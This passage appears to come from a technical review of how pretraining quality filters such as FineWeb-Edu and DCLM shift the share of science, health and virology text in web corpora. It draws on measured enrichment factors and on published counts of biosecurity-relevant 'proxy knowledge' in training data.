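By these counts, DCLM's classifier selected 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's selected, and FineWeb-Edu's selected 16% of those that DCLM's did. Some overlap would occur by chance. In a related test on 13 snapshots, DCLM's classifier labelled about 11% of the text as high quality, so it should also select roughly 11% of what an unrelated filter selects. The 22% overlap is about twice that, which is still low for two filters that are both supposed to detect quality.

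The websites differ too. Su and colleagues listed the 1,000 domains that supplied the most pages to each selection, and only 368 were on both lists. FineWeb-Edu's top 20 includes Britannica, Wikipedia, NASA and the publisher of the journal *Science*. None of these is in DCLM's top 20, which includes LiveJournal, the film database IMDb and a fan fiction site.

Each list includes medical sites that the other lacks. Only FineWeb-Edu's list includes the American Academy of Family Physicians and African Journals Online, while only DCLM's includes a site for people caring for elderly relatives and a magazine about attention deficit disorder. These examples come from the first 20 names in alphabetical order, so they illustrate a difference between professional and lay writing but don't measure it.

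DCLM's classifier selects some biomedical text. Its selection includes 9,091 pages from the website of the US National Institutes of Health (0.12% of the total), compared with 10,624 in FineWeb-Edu's (0.21%). The site hosts both patient information and research articles, and the domain counts don't show which kinds of pages each classifier chose, so the two could have chosen quite different ones.

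### Combining the filters

Su and colleagues wanted to use this disagreement. They estimate that FineWeb-Edu has only about 0.2 trillion distinct tokens after near-duplicates are removed, and that DCLM has about 1 trillion. Both are small for a training run of 15 trillion tokens, and repeating the same text many times brings diminishing returns.

Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers. Two are NVIDIA's versions of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, one trained on ratings from Mixtral 8x22B and the other on ratings from Nemotron-4 340B. The third is the DCLM classifier. Nemotron-CC leaves out the original FineWeb-Edu classifier for licensing reasons, because its ratings came from Llama 3.

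Each classifier ranks all the pages and divides them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three group numbers, so a page in the top 5% of any one ranking gets a 19. To test how useful each group was, the team continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on another 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from that group. They used the results to merge the 20 groups into five quality levels. On the 13 snapshots, the combined method labelled 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for the three classifiers individually.

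Taking the highest of the three scores selects every document that at least one classifier would select on its own. An educational classifier may select a journal's explanation of how the kidneys work even if the text has no answer-like phrasing, and DCLM's may select a rambling but informative forum reply about antibodies that the educational classifiers reject. The combined selection therefore contains at least as much scientific text as any single one, and usually more.

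The share of science can still fall when two filters are combined. Suppose one filter keeps 100 pages, 40 of them scientific, and another keeps 140 pages, 28 of them scientific. If they have 22 pages in common, including 10 scientific ones, the union holds 218 pages, of which 58 are scientific. Compared with the first filter alone, the amount of science rises from 40 pages to 58, but its share drops from 40% to 27%. These numbers are invented, except that the overlap matches the one in the Nemotron-CC comparison. Because an enrichment factor compares shares, it can miss an increase in the variety of scientific text in a model's training data.

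Hugging Face mixed the two finished corpora instead. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) trained small models on each corpus and found that those trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style tests, while those trained on DCLM did better on common-sense tests. They started training their 1.7-billion-parameter model with web text that was 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. After 8 trillion of the 11 trillion training tokens, they reversed the ratio because further tests showed a slight gain on one version of MMLU.

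These ratios give FineWeb-Edu more weight than its size would. If the team had pooled the two corpora without reweighting them, FineWeb-Edu would have made up about 25% of the text. At 60/40, an average FineWeb-Edu token appears in training more than four times as often as an average DCLM token, and at 40/60 about twice as often. Two developers with the same corpora could therefore train on quite different amounts of textbook-like science, depending on the ratio they choose.

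For the 360-million and 135-million-parameter versions, Ben Allal and colleagues ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier over DCLM, removed pages that scored 0 and kept only some of those that scored 1 or 2. *IMU-1* also applies the educational score to DCLM's text, with a stricter minimum. A page then has to both resemble an answer and teach something. The DCLM classifier should exclude many journal articles, and the educational classifier should then exclude many casual explanations.

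### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use both classifiers, though increasingly as components or baselines. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DCLM's classifier with a second fastText classifier, whose positive examples include pages that a language model rated as highly educational. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends both classifiers to other languages and keeps the top 10% of pages ranked by each. Models trained on the two selections performed about equally well. Because the original English classifiers select such different pages, similar benchmark results are weak evidence that two corpora cover similar subjects.

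*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) rates whole websites by the median score of their pages on ten fastText classifiers, including DCLM's, three from Nemotron-CC, GneissWeb's topic scorers for science and medicine, and one that imitates FineWeb-Edu's. If crawlers used these ratings to choose which sites to visit, quality classifiers would influence the mix of subjects before anyone filtered a page.

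Other teams have replaced the two classifiers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that both agreed only weakly with judgments of quality in tests. Beam's developers trained two new classifiers on several hundred thousand pages sampled across topics and formats, and both outperformed the public ones in all three evaluations. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that filters with a single measure of quality narrow the range of subjects and push out rare knowledge. Their small model gives each page nine scores, and the final selection adds up four of them: knowledge, educational value, practical help and reasoning. A high knowledge score can therefore offset a low educational score on a specialist page. The selection also favours pages that differ from the rest of the corpus.

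*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a way to keep DCLM's method while limiting its effect on the mix of subjects. The Allen Institute for AI trained a new fastText classifier, using OpenHermes, ELI5 and two collections of chatbot conversations as the good examples. A separate classifier sorted all pages into 24 topics. The team ranked the pages in each topic by quality and divided each ranking into 20 tiers, which gave 480 groups to draw from. A science page is ranked only against other pages on its topic, and the developers set the topic's share of the corpus themselves. Within the topic, the quality ranking still places answer-like explanations above technical reports.

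## How much the filters raise the share of science and health text

For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI could set the share of science text because it had first labelled every page by topic. The topic categories came from WebOrganizer, a tool built by researchers at Princeton and the institute. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used the tool to measure how quality filters change these shares when nobody sets them. FineWeb-Edu's classifier nearly quadrupled the share of science and technology text and more than doubled the share of health text. DCLM's classifier doubled the share of science text and raised the share of health text only slightly.

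### The enrichment factor

In symbols, a topic's enrichment factor *E* is

*E* = P(topic | kept) / P(topic)

P(topic) is the share of tokens in the unfiltered corpus that come from pages on the topic. P(topic | kept) is the same share among the tokens that the filter keeps.

The enrichment factor alone doesn't show how much of a topic's text survives. Bayes' rule, which relates a conditional probability to its reverse, gives the missing quantity:

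P(kept | topic) = P(topic | kept) × P(kept) / P(topic) = *E* × *r*

where *r* = P(kept) is the retention rate for the corpus as a whole. A filter that keeps 10% of all text and triples the share of chemistry therefore keeps 30% of the chemistry text and discards the other 70%.

A filter can keep at most all of a topic's text, so *E* is at most 1/*r*. A filter that keeps 15% of the text can multiply a topic's share by at most 6.7, and one that keeps half can at most double it. A small enrichment factor may therefore mean only that the filter removes little text.

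Dividing both sides by *r* gives *E* = P(kept | topic) / P(kept), so a filter enriches a topic if text on that topic is more likely than average to pass. When the filter is a minimum score, only the fraction of the topic's text above that minimum matters, so a topic with a low average score can still gain share if enough of its pages score high.

### How WebOrganizer labels pages

WebOrganizer gives every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The format describes the page's style, purpose and origin. A research paper on the liver would have the topic Health and the format Academic Writing. Because every page has both labels, adding a topic's share to a format's share can count some pages twice.

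The Science & Technology topic covers physics, chemistry, biology, environmental science, mathematics, statistics, biotechnology and engineering. Health covers medicine, wellness, mental health, nutrition and veterinary science. Neither topic has a separate category for biology, so the measurements don't show how its share changes. Educational pages count under the subject they teach, so a lesson on cells is in Science & Technology, not Education & Jobs.

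Wettig and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct as their reference for correct labels and, like FineWeb-Edu's developers, trained small classifiers to imitate the large model. One classifier labels topics and the other labels formats, and each has about 140 million parameters. The researchers trained both first on a million labels from a much smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 labels from the large one. The classifiers read a page's address and text, up to 8,192 tokens in total, which is far more than FineWeb-Edu's classifier reads.

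On test pages, the small classifiers agreed with the large model, Llama, on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats. These figures cover only pages where Llama was at least 75% confident in its label, which was 86% of pages for topics and 79% for formats. Agreement is presumably lower on the remaining, more ambiguous pages. When the categories and examples came in a different order, Llama repeated its topic label 98% of the time on the confident pages. All of these figures measure agreement with Llama, whose labels may differ from people's judgments.

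Random labelling errors tend to make enrichment look smaller than it is. Suppose, with invented error rates, that the classifier recognises 90% of science text and mislabels 1% of everything else as science. If it reports that science rose from 4.1% to 15.8%, the true shares would be about 3.5% and 16.6%, an enrichment factor of 4.8 instead of 3.8. The gap arises because mislabelled text makes up a larger part of the science category before filtering, when the category is small, than after. Errors could also exaggerate enrichment if the classifier tends to label dry, explanatory pages on other subjects as science, because a quality filter may favour those pages.

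### What each classifier kept

Wettig and colleagues began with 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from the DCLM project. Rule-based cleaning and deduplication left 200 billion. They scored every page with both quality classifiers and, for each classifier, kept the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the cleaned text. Because both selections have the same size and source, differences between them come from the classifiers.

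The table shows the share of text in selected categories, with enrichment factors in parentheses.

| Category | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu's classifier | DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topics** | | | |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% (3.8) | 8.4% (2.0) |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% (2.2) | 7.6% (1.2) |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% (4.0) | 3.2% (1.4) |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5% | 8.7% (1.6) | 3.5% (0.6) |
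| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% (1.1) | 12.4% (1.6) |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% (0.2) | 8.8% (1.1) |
| **Formats** | | | |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 9.7% (3.6) | 4.9% (1.8) |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% (4.2) | 6.9% (1.9) |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8% | 1.2% (1.5) | 2.6% (3.2) |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 4.1% (0.4) | 2.8% (0.2) |

Science and health together made up 10.6% of the text before filtering, 30.1% of the text FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected, and 16.0% of the text DCLM's classifier selected. Under FineWeb-Edu's classifier, history's share grew by a slightly larger factor than science's, which is consistent with a rating prompt under which text scores higher for relevance to school curricula.

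FineWeb-Edu's classifier changes the mix of topics much more than DCLM's does. The topics that grew gained a total of 36 percentage points with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 20 with DCLM's. For formats, the totals are close, at 31 and 28 points. This fits the difference in the two classifiers' training examples.

The share of academic writing, which includes research papers, abstracts, theses and literature reviews in all fields, rose 3.6-fold. This increase is more surprising because Penedo and colleagues had tried to keep Llama from favouring such text. It supports Hugging Face's warning that the classifier may overrate academic-looking pages. However, keeping 15% of the text probably means accepting many pages that score below the real FineWeb-Edu's minimum, and the share of academic writing could be different at that higher minimum.

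DCLM's classifier also raised the share of academic writing, by a factor of 1.8, although papers don't read like forum answers. Multiplying that factor by the overall retention rate gives the proportion of academic text it kept, about 27%. The academic share rose because the classifier rejected other text at an even higher rate, including about 96% of the text on product pages.

The figures for health cover very different kinds of text. *Where Does the Signal Live?* divides medical web pages into 15 groups, from descriptions of clinics to laboratory research. Even among pages with an educational score of 4 or 5, the density of medical terms varied widely. A larger share of health text could therefore mean more patient advice, more biomedical science or both.

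A check on DCLM's classifier suggests that it keeps a much larger share of serious medical writing than of health pages in general. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, labelled 23.6 billion web pages by subject, page type, depth of reasoning and other features. They selected medical pages that were mainly academic or reference material, showed some reasoning and appeared technically correct. They then applied DCLM's classifier, with the same minimum score as in the DCLM corpus, to these pages and to a broader selection of science, engineering, medical and computing pages.

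| Selection | Tokens before | Tokens kept | Pages before | Pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 433 billion | 205 billion (47%) | 235 million | 81 million (35%) |
| Science, engineering, medicine, computing | 1,742 billion | 912 billion (52%) | 1 billion | 342 million (34%) |

According to Wettig and colleagues' figures, DCLM's classifier kept only about 18% of health text. It accepts nearly half of the health text in Hojel and colleagues' data. The two results are compatible because Hojel and colleagues had already removed the advertisements, personal pages and news that make up much of the health text online.

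Calculating an exact enrichment factor would require knowing what share of all Essential-Web pages meet this minimum score. In DCLM's own collection, the top 10% of pages met it. If the share were similar in Essential-Web, the enrichment factor for the selected medical pages would be about 3.5.

The table also shows that the medical pages that passed averaged about 2,500 tokens and those that failed about 1,500, so the classifier kept a larger fraction of the tokens than of the pages. Shares by page and by token can therefore differ considerably for the same filter.

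### Why "quality" favours science

Whether a filter raises the share of science text depends on how it defines quality. Wettig and colleagues showed this by looking for the best mixture of topics and formats for two benchmarks. They trained 1,024 tiny models, half on different mixtures of topics and half on different mixtures of formats, and fitted a statistical model that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture.

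| Share of text | Before filtering | Best predicted mixture for MMLU | Best predicted mixture for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% |

A developer who optimised only for HellaSwag, a common-sense test, would cut the share of science text roughly in half, while one who optimised only for MMLU would multiply it by 6.4, almost the limit of 6.5 that the researchers set to avoid running out of pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier produced a health share of 14.3%, almost the same as in the MMLU mixture. This similarity is not very surprising, because Penedo and colleagues chose the classifier's threshold partly for its effect on exams like MMLU.

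Some quality scores hardly affect the mix of subjects. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) describes a Chinese web corpus with a quality score and a subject label for each text. Within each range of quality scores, the shares of its 11 subjects, which include medicine, were close to their shares in the whole corpus. How much a filter raises the share of science therefore depends on its classifier and threshold, and the figures for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM may not apply to other filters.

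### A larger share of a smaller corpus

A filter can raise the share of science text in a dataset while still removing much of that text. The table gives amounts in billions of tokens, calculated from the shares that Wettig and colleagues report. The percentages show how much of each category's original text the filter kept.

| | Full corpus | Random 30 billion tokens | FineWeb-Edu's top 30 billion | DCLM's top 30 billion |
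|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 8.2 | 1.2 | 4.7 (58%) | 2.5 (31%) |
| Health | 13.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 (33%) | 2.3 (18%) |
| Academic Writing | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 (54%) | 1.5 (27%) |

Suppose a developer can train a model on at most 30 billion tokens. A random sample of the unfiltered corpus would contain 1.2 billion tokens of science. FineWeb-Edu's selection would contain 4.7 billion, nearly four times as many. But the filtering also removes 3.5 billion tokens of science and 8.7 billion of health text from the full corpus.

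The comparison changes if the developer trains on 200 billion tokens. The unfiltered corpus is large enough to supply them in a single pass, which includes 8.2 billion tokens of science. The filtered corpus has only 30 billion tokens, so training takes 6.7 passes through it. Those passes include about 32 billion tokens of science, but only 4.7 billion of them are distinct. Filtering therefore makes science almost four times as large a share of training, but reduces the amount of distinct scientific text by 42%.

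A worry about dangerous knowledge could concern a subject's share of the training data, its absolute amount, or how many times the model trains on the same page. The share determines how much of a fixed training run goes to the subject. The absolute amount limits which facts the model can encounter, because a detail that appears only on discarded pages is lost even if the subject's share rises. The number of exposures may affect how well the model remembers a rare fact. A filter can raise one of these quantities while lowering another, so a claim that a corpus contains "more science" is ambiguous unless it is clear which one has increased.

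The real FineWeb-Edu is more selective than this experiment, keeping 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (8.7%). The work discussed here does not include WebOrganizer's measurement at exactly this rate, but the definitions still limit what the result could be. The following estimates assume that FineWeb has about the same mix of topics as the 200-billion-token corpus and that the classifier ranks its pages similarly.

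If the enrichment factor for science stayed at 3.8, FineWeb-Edu would contain about 0.2 trillion tokens of science, a third of the 0.6 trillion in FineWeb. A stricter minimum score could raise the factor if science pages are more common among the highest scores. But every page that passes a stricter minimum also passes a looser one, so the filter can't keep more than the 58% of science text it kept before. That caps the enrichment factor at 58% / 8.7%, or about 6.7, and the share of science at about 27%. The factor could also fall below 3.8, for instance because the rating prompt penalises difficult material at the highest scores.

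The same reasoning applies to Hugging Face's less strictly filtered version, which has 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36% of FineWeb. It must keep between 58% and 100% of FineWeb's science text, so science should make up between 6.6% and 11.4% of that version. Developers who switch from it to the standard FineWeb-Edu probably increase the share of science but lose some scientific text.

FineWeb-Edu also contains repeated pages. Su and colleagues estimate that it has 0.2 trillion distinct tokens, which would mean that a model sees the average distinct passage more than six times in a single pass. If frequently crawled sites such as encyclopedias have more copies than obscure ones, the model will see their version of a subject more often during that pass.

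### FineWeb's own analysis of topics

Before WebOrganizer existed, Penedo and colleagues looked for a shift in topics between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. They took 50,000 pages from each and used a small model to turn every page into an embedding. They compressed the embeddings to two dimensions, clustered the combined sample to find its 100 densest groups of pages, and had Llama 3.1 70B name the groups. They then subtracted each group's share of FineWeb from its share of FineWeb-Edu.

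The paper's text highlights gains for "Education, Learning, Teaching" and "History, Culture, Politics". Categories that lost share include business and finance, entertainment, and travel and real estate. WebOrganizer's results are largely similar for history and for the categories that lost share. Under FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the enrichment factor is 0.5 for Finance & Business, 0.2 for Entertainment and 0.4 for Travel. The main difference is that the paper's summary doesn't mention science, which gained the most in WebOrganizer's results.

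Much of this probably comes from how the categories are defined. Clustering groups pages by overall similarity, so a lesson plan on photosynthesis might join other lesson plans under "Education, Learning, Teaching", whereas WebOrganizer's rule assigns it to science. That leaves WebOrganizer's Education & Jobs category with subjects such as teaching methods, academia and job training, and its share rises only 1.6-fold.

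The clusters are also much narrower than WebOrganizer's topics, and the chart shows only those whose share changed by at least half a percentage point. In WebOrganizer's data, the share of science rose by 11.7 points. If 30 clusters had shared that gain equally, each would have grown by 0.39 points and the chart would have shown none of them.

Using differences instead of ratios also hides growth in small subjects. A subject that grows from 10% to 13% of the corpus gains 3 points, although its enrichment factor is only 1.3. One that grows from 0.1% to 0.4% has an enrichment factor of 4 but gains only 0.3 points, so it does not appear in the chart. The sample was large enough to detect such a change, which would be an increase from about 50 pages to about 200. The omitted clusters could matter more than the charted ones to anyone interested in a narrow field of biology.

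Penedo and colleagues counted pages, so a long research paper had no more weight than a short quiz, while WebOrganizer's shares reflect the amount of text. Penedo and colleagues also compared the finished corpora, using FineWeb-Edu's actual minimum score as the cut-off, where WebOrganizer used the top 15%. WebOrganizer is the better source for how much the share of science and health text rises, because its categories are defined in advance and its shares can be turned into ratios. The cluster analysis by Penedo and colleagues is evidence that the released corpus shifted in broadly the same way.

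### Different thresholds for science and medicine

Not every filter favours science. IBM's researchers met the opposite problem when they built *GneissWeb*, a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens selected from FineWeb. Besides classifiers, they wanted a filter for pages that are hard to read, and they chose a formula called McAlpine-EFLAW:

readability score = (number of words + number of words with at most three letters) / number of sentences

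A higher score means harder text. A passage of 100 words, 30 of them short, scores 26 if it has five sentences and 13 if it has ten. The formula doesn't measure what the words mean, so a rambling advertisement and a careful description of an experiment can get the same score.

The researchers compared scores by subject in three FineWeb snapshots. Scores for pages on science, education, technology and medical health were distributed differently from the rest and were higher on average, because many of these pages require more education to read. A single upper limit for all subjects would have removed good pages in these categories just for being difficult. A smaller fraction of their text than average would have passed the filter, so their share of the data would have fallen.

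They also found different distributions of tokens per character. Extreme values often indicate garbled or otherwise abnormal text, but the normal range depends on the subject. Both differences are in the form of the text, not in its educational score.

IBM responded by using more lenient limits for the four technical categories. The team trained a small classifier to recognise pages in each category, then tuned the limits by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 35 billion tokens. The readability filter raised the average benchmark score from 51.9% to 53.2%, and the tokens-per-character filter raised it to about 52.8%. Extending the lenient readability limit to news, politics, business and finance made the results worse.

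GneissWeb's final recipe requires a page to pass at least one of two quality classifiers and at least one of two subject-dependent filters. This gives difficult scientific and medical pages a better chance of passing than a uniform rule would. GneissWeb still isn't as heavy in science as FineWeb-Edu can be, because it keeps about two thirds of FineWeb's text. No topic's share can therefore grow by more than a factor of about 1.5, so science that started at 4.1% could reach 6.2% at most.

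## From science in general to virology in particular

No published study appears to have measured how much virology a web corpus contains before and after applying either FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's classifier. The claim that these filters raise the share of virology is therefore inferred from broader categories. The inference is fairly strong for introductory virology with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but weak for research-level virology. With DCLM's classifier, it is unclear whether the share rises or falls.

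### Why broad categories hide virology

WebOrganizer's science category, whose share FineWeb-Edu's classifier nearly quadrupled, runs from mathematics to engineering. The enrichment factor of such a category is a weighted average over its subfields:

*E*(category) = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*E*ₙ

Here *E*ᵢ is the enrichment factor of subfield *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that subfield's share of the category's text before filtering.

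A small subfield barely affects this average. Suppose virology makes up 1% of science text. If the filter removes every page on viruses, virology's factor is 0, and the rest of science needs an average factor of 3.84 to give 3.8 for science as a whole. If virology's factor is 6.7, the maximum for a filter that keeps 15% of the text, the rest needs an average of 3.77. Measuring science as a whole therefore can't show where virology's factor falls between 0 and 6.7.

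A different problem with the health category is that much of it isn't science. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, researchers at Doctolib, a French health technology company, sorted 18.9 million French web pages on health into 15 groups. The largest were public health and policy (21.9%), patient education and lifestyle (19.9%) and commercial pages (14.5%). Wellness and supplements made up another 7.4%, and biomedical science only 2.7%. The English-language web may have a different mix, but a filter could easily double the share of health text by favouring advice on sleep and diet.

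Virology is also spread across WebOrganizer's categories. A page on how a virus copies itself is biology, which falls under science, while a page on treating hepatitis falls under health. Pages about vaccination campaigns could count as health or politics. Adding the science and health figures would not measure virology, because it is a small part of both.

### How much virology would have to pass

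FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so virology's share of the data rises unless the classifier rejects at least about 91% of virology text.

That would make virology very different from the rest of science. When Wettig and colleagues kept the top 15% of their corpus by educational score, 58% of science text and 33% of health text passed. Virology's share would grow even if its pass rate were well below both, as long as it was above 15%.

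DCLM's classifier leaves a smaller margin. At the same overall rate of 15%, it kept 31% of science text but only 18% of health text. If most virology online resembles ordinary health pages but passes slightly less often, the classifier would reduce virology's share.

These comparisons give a reasonable starting guess, but virology may differ from science and health as a whole. It is more technical than most health text online, and schools teach less virology than cell biology. The filters' effect on virology therefore depends on how the classifiers treat technical biomedical writing. There is some indirect evidence on this.

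### Evidence that technical text can pass

Penedo and colleagues tested models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu with Paloma, a collection of texts from many sources. Paloma measures how well a model predicts each kind of text, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The FineWeb-Edu model had a lower perplexity on research papers from S2ORC, a large academic collection.

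But S2ORC covers many fields, and a better overall score doesn't show which ones the model improved on. Perplexity also averages over every token, including the stock phrases that papers in all fields share. A model could improve by learning how academics write, without training on any more virology.

Two later projects rated biomedical text directly. For *Biomed-Enriched*, Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie (2025) split about 4.5 million open-access articles from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, into 133 million paragraphs. They had Llama 3.1 70B rate 400,000 of these for educational value, then trained a smaller model on those ratings to score the rest. The mean score was 3.48 out of 5 and the median was 4. Reviews scored highest, with 86.9% of their paragraphs scoring 4, compared with 78.7% for studies and 57.0% for descriptions of individual patients.

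The Doctolib team scored its French health pages in a similar way. The 31% of pages that scored 3 or higher contained over half of the words, so they must have been, on average, more than twice as long as the rest. The team also scored a collection of PubMed texts translated into French, which had an average score of 4.10.

Both projects rewrote FineWeb-Edu's prompt for a different kind of learner, so these numbers may not mean that an educational filter would keep most biomedical research.

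| | FineWeb-Edu | PubMed paragraphs | French health pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended learner | Grade-school pupil | College student of biomedical sciences | Medical student or health professional |
| Scale | 0 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| Text the small model scores | First 512 tokens of a page | One paragraph | Up to 8,192 tokens of a page |
| What earns the third point | Key concepts from school curricula | Key concepts from college-level biomedical curricula | Specific and dense medical content |
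| Result | About 8% of general web text scores at least 3 | Median score of 4 | Over half of the words score at least 3 |

The change of intended learner matters most at the third point, which decides whether a page enters FineWeb-Edu. Under Touchent and colleagues' prompt, a paragraph on how antibodies bind to a virus could earn that point because the topic belongs in a college course. The Doctolib prompt goes further and rewards medical content for being dense. The original prompt gives no credit for density, which may make a page less suitable for a school.

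*Where Does the Signal Live?* compares the result for French health pages with FineWeb-Edu's 8% and concludes that selecting medical pages already raises quality. That may be true, but the two results differ in subject, prompt, scoring model and language. The scale used for the French pages also awards points for medical content, which should raise their scores.

Touchent and colleagues scored only scientific articles, so their results don't show how PubMed text would compare with ordinary web pages on the same scale. The researchers also didn't report virology separately. Of the paragraphs they classed as biomedical, 75.3% scored 4, compared with 44.0% of those they classed as clinical, and paragraphs from virology papers could fall into either class.

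The two projects are more informative about what happens when a developer changes the target level. Touchent and colleagues kept the structure of FineWeb-Edu's prompt, including the remark that text can earn the third point even if it is too complex for beginners, but made college students the learners. Most research prose then scored well above the usual minimum of 3. A developer who wanted a more advanced version of FineWeb-Edu could make a similar change and would probably admit much more technical virology.

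Running the original classifier on the PubMed paragraphs would be a much better test, and it would take little work because both are public. If fewer than about 9% of the virology paragraphs scored 3 or higher, there would be much less reason to worry about FineWeb-Edu, at least for research papers.

### What a school-level filter may leave out

The strongest reason to doubt an increase is that FineWeb-Edu targets grade-school material. Schools teach what a virus is, how it differs from a bacterium and how vaccines work, but not the methods of a virology laboratory. A page on those school topics can easily earn the third point, while a paper on the structure of one viral protein may not.

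The Doctolib researchers argue that educational filters favour coherent prose with lay explanations, which dilutes specialist vocabulary. They measured this by calculating medical-term density, the fraction of a document's characters that belong to medical terms.

| Collection | Mean educational score | Mean medical-term density |
|---|---|---|
| NACHOS, an existing French medical corpus | 1.32 | 0.374 |
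| PubMed texts translated into French | 4.10 | 0.199 |
| The team's own corpus, mostly from the web | 2.09 | 0.079 |

NACHOS has the most medical vocabulary and the lowest educational score. This is weak evidence for the researchers' argument, because the median NACHOS document has only 11 words, which is hardly enough to explain anything. The translated PubMed texts have more than twice the density of medical vocabulary of the web corpus and a much higher educational score. Within the French web pages, density tended to rise with the score, though it varied widely at every level. Dense medical vocabulary is compatible with a high score when the intended learner is a medical student, but it may not be when the learner is a child.

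DCLM's classifier has no stated target level, but half of its good examples came from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. A web page that explains in similar language why flu vaccines change every year should score well, but a paper's methods section shares little of that language.

However, both classifiers raised the share of academic writing in WebOrganizer's data, so they evidently keep many papers even though they score simpler text higher. But that category includes history essays and education research, which a lay reader can follow much more easily than molecular biology, so the papers that pass could come mostly from such fields.

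Both sides could therefore be partly right. A filter could keep most introductory pages on viruses and reject most specialist ones, so virology's share of the data would rise while the share of research-level virology fell. A single enrichment factor for all of virology would not show this difference.

### What Deep Ignorance counted

O'Brien and colleagues have come closest to publishing a count. They searched DCLM's text in two stages for the proxy knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests, so they could remove this material before training.

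For the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that contain proxy knowledge. The team dropped terms that were too common in other biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents containing two or more of these terms went on to the second stage, where a classifier estimated the probability that each contained proxy knowledge. The classifier processed long documents in chunks and flagged a document if the probability for any chunk exceeded a threshold. The table shows the results for the team's strictest definition of proxy knowledge, with a threshold of 0.5.

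| | Web text from DCLM | Annealing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Documents searched | 410 million | 89 million |
| Flagged by the keyword list | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

The two figures for DCLM's web text differ ninefold, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. It would be badly wrong to conclude from the keyword figure alone that one page in 12 concerns dangerous biology.

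This problem is worse on the web than in the team's tests of the keyword list. On documents with known labels, the list found 98% of those with proxy knowledge, with a precision between 44% and 58%. But over a third of the test documents contained proxy knowledge, a far larger share than on the web. Precision falls as the target becomes rarer, because the same false-alarm rate then applies to more harmless documents for each document that contains the target.

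A better estimate comes from about 75,000 DCLM pages that the keyword list had flagged and Llama then judged. By the team's counts, Llama found proxy knowledge in about 11% of them. If that rate applies to all the flagged pages, about 0.96% of DCLM's documents contain proxy knowledge, almost the same as the classifier's 0.94%. Some agreement was to be expected, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's judgments. Both figures may also be too high, because Llama's instructions were to count borderline cases and to lean towards counting technical text about COVID-19.

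O'Brien and colleagues say that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, and their examples make this plausible. The documents they removed from the annealing mix included a news report on oil prices during a wave of COVID-19 and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. These were flagged at a threshold much lower than 0.5, which flagged 4.96% of the mix, so the 0.5 threshold may have avoided some such errors.

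Proxy knowledge includes some laboratory biology that isn't about viruses, and it leaves out most of what schools and patient leaflets say about viruses. A simple page on measles, for example, might contain none of the listed terms. The true share of virology in DCLM could therefore be higher or lower than 0.94%, even if the count of proxy knowledge were perfect.

The more serious gap is that the team counted only text that DCLM's classifier had already selected. Measuring the classifier's effect would require running the same search on the pages it rejected. The enrichment factor would be about 1.9 if 0.5% of the unfiltered pages contained proxy knowledge, but about 0.5 if 2% did, which would mean the classifier had made the material rarer. Both percentages are invented, and the counts can't be used to tell which is closer to the true figure.

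The annealing mix does not provide the missing comparison either, because its rate is higher as a result of the sources the team chose. They included more science than in a similar mix for another model. Research papers from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, make up 23% of the mix's tokens, and most of the documents that the filters removed came from there.

The mix allows a rough estimate of how much more proxy knowledge papers contain than web pages. If the classifier flagged 0.94% of the DCLM pages in the mix, as it did in the main corpus, those pages would account for about 0.2 million of the 1.8 million flagged documents. If all the others were papers, the classifier flagged about 5% of the papers, five times the rate for web pages. The true figure is somewhat lower, because a few of the flagged documents came from other sources. A quality filter that lets in more academic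 writing could therefore raise the share of proxy knowledge considerably, if the papers it selects cover a similar range of fields.

### A study that would answer the question

A direct answer would require labelling one crawl by subject and education level, scoring the same pages with both classifiers, and comparing each subject's share before and after filtering. Much of this work is already done. *Essential-Web v1.0* labels each page by subject and by the level of education a reader needs. Its subject codes are modelled on the Dewey Decimal System, which libraries use to arrange books. The first digit gives a broad area such as science, the second a field such as mathematics, and the third a branch such as algebra.

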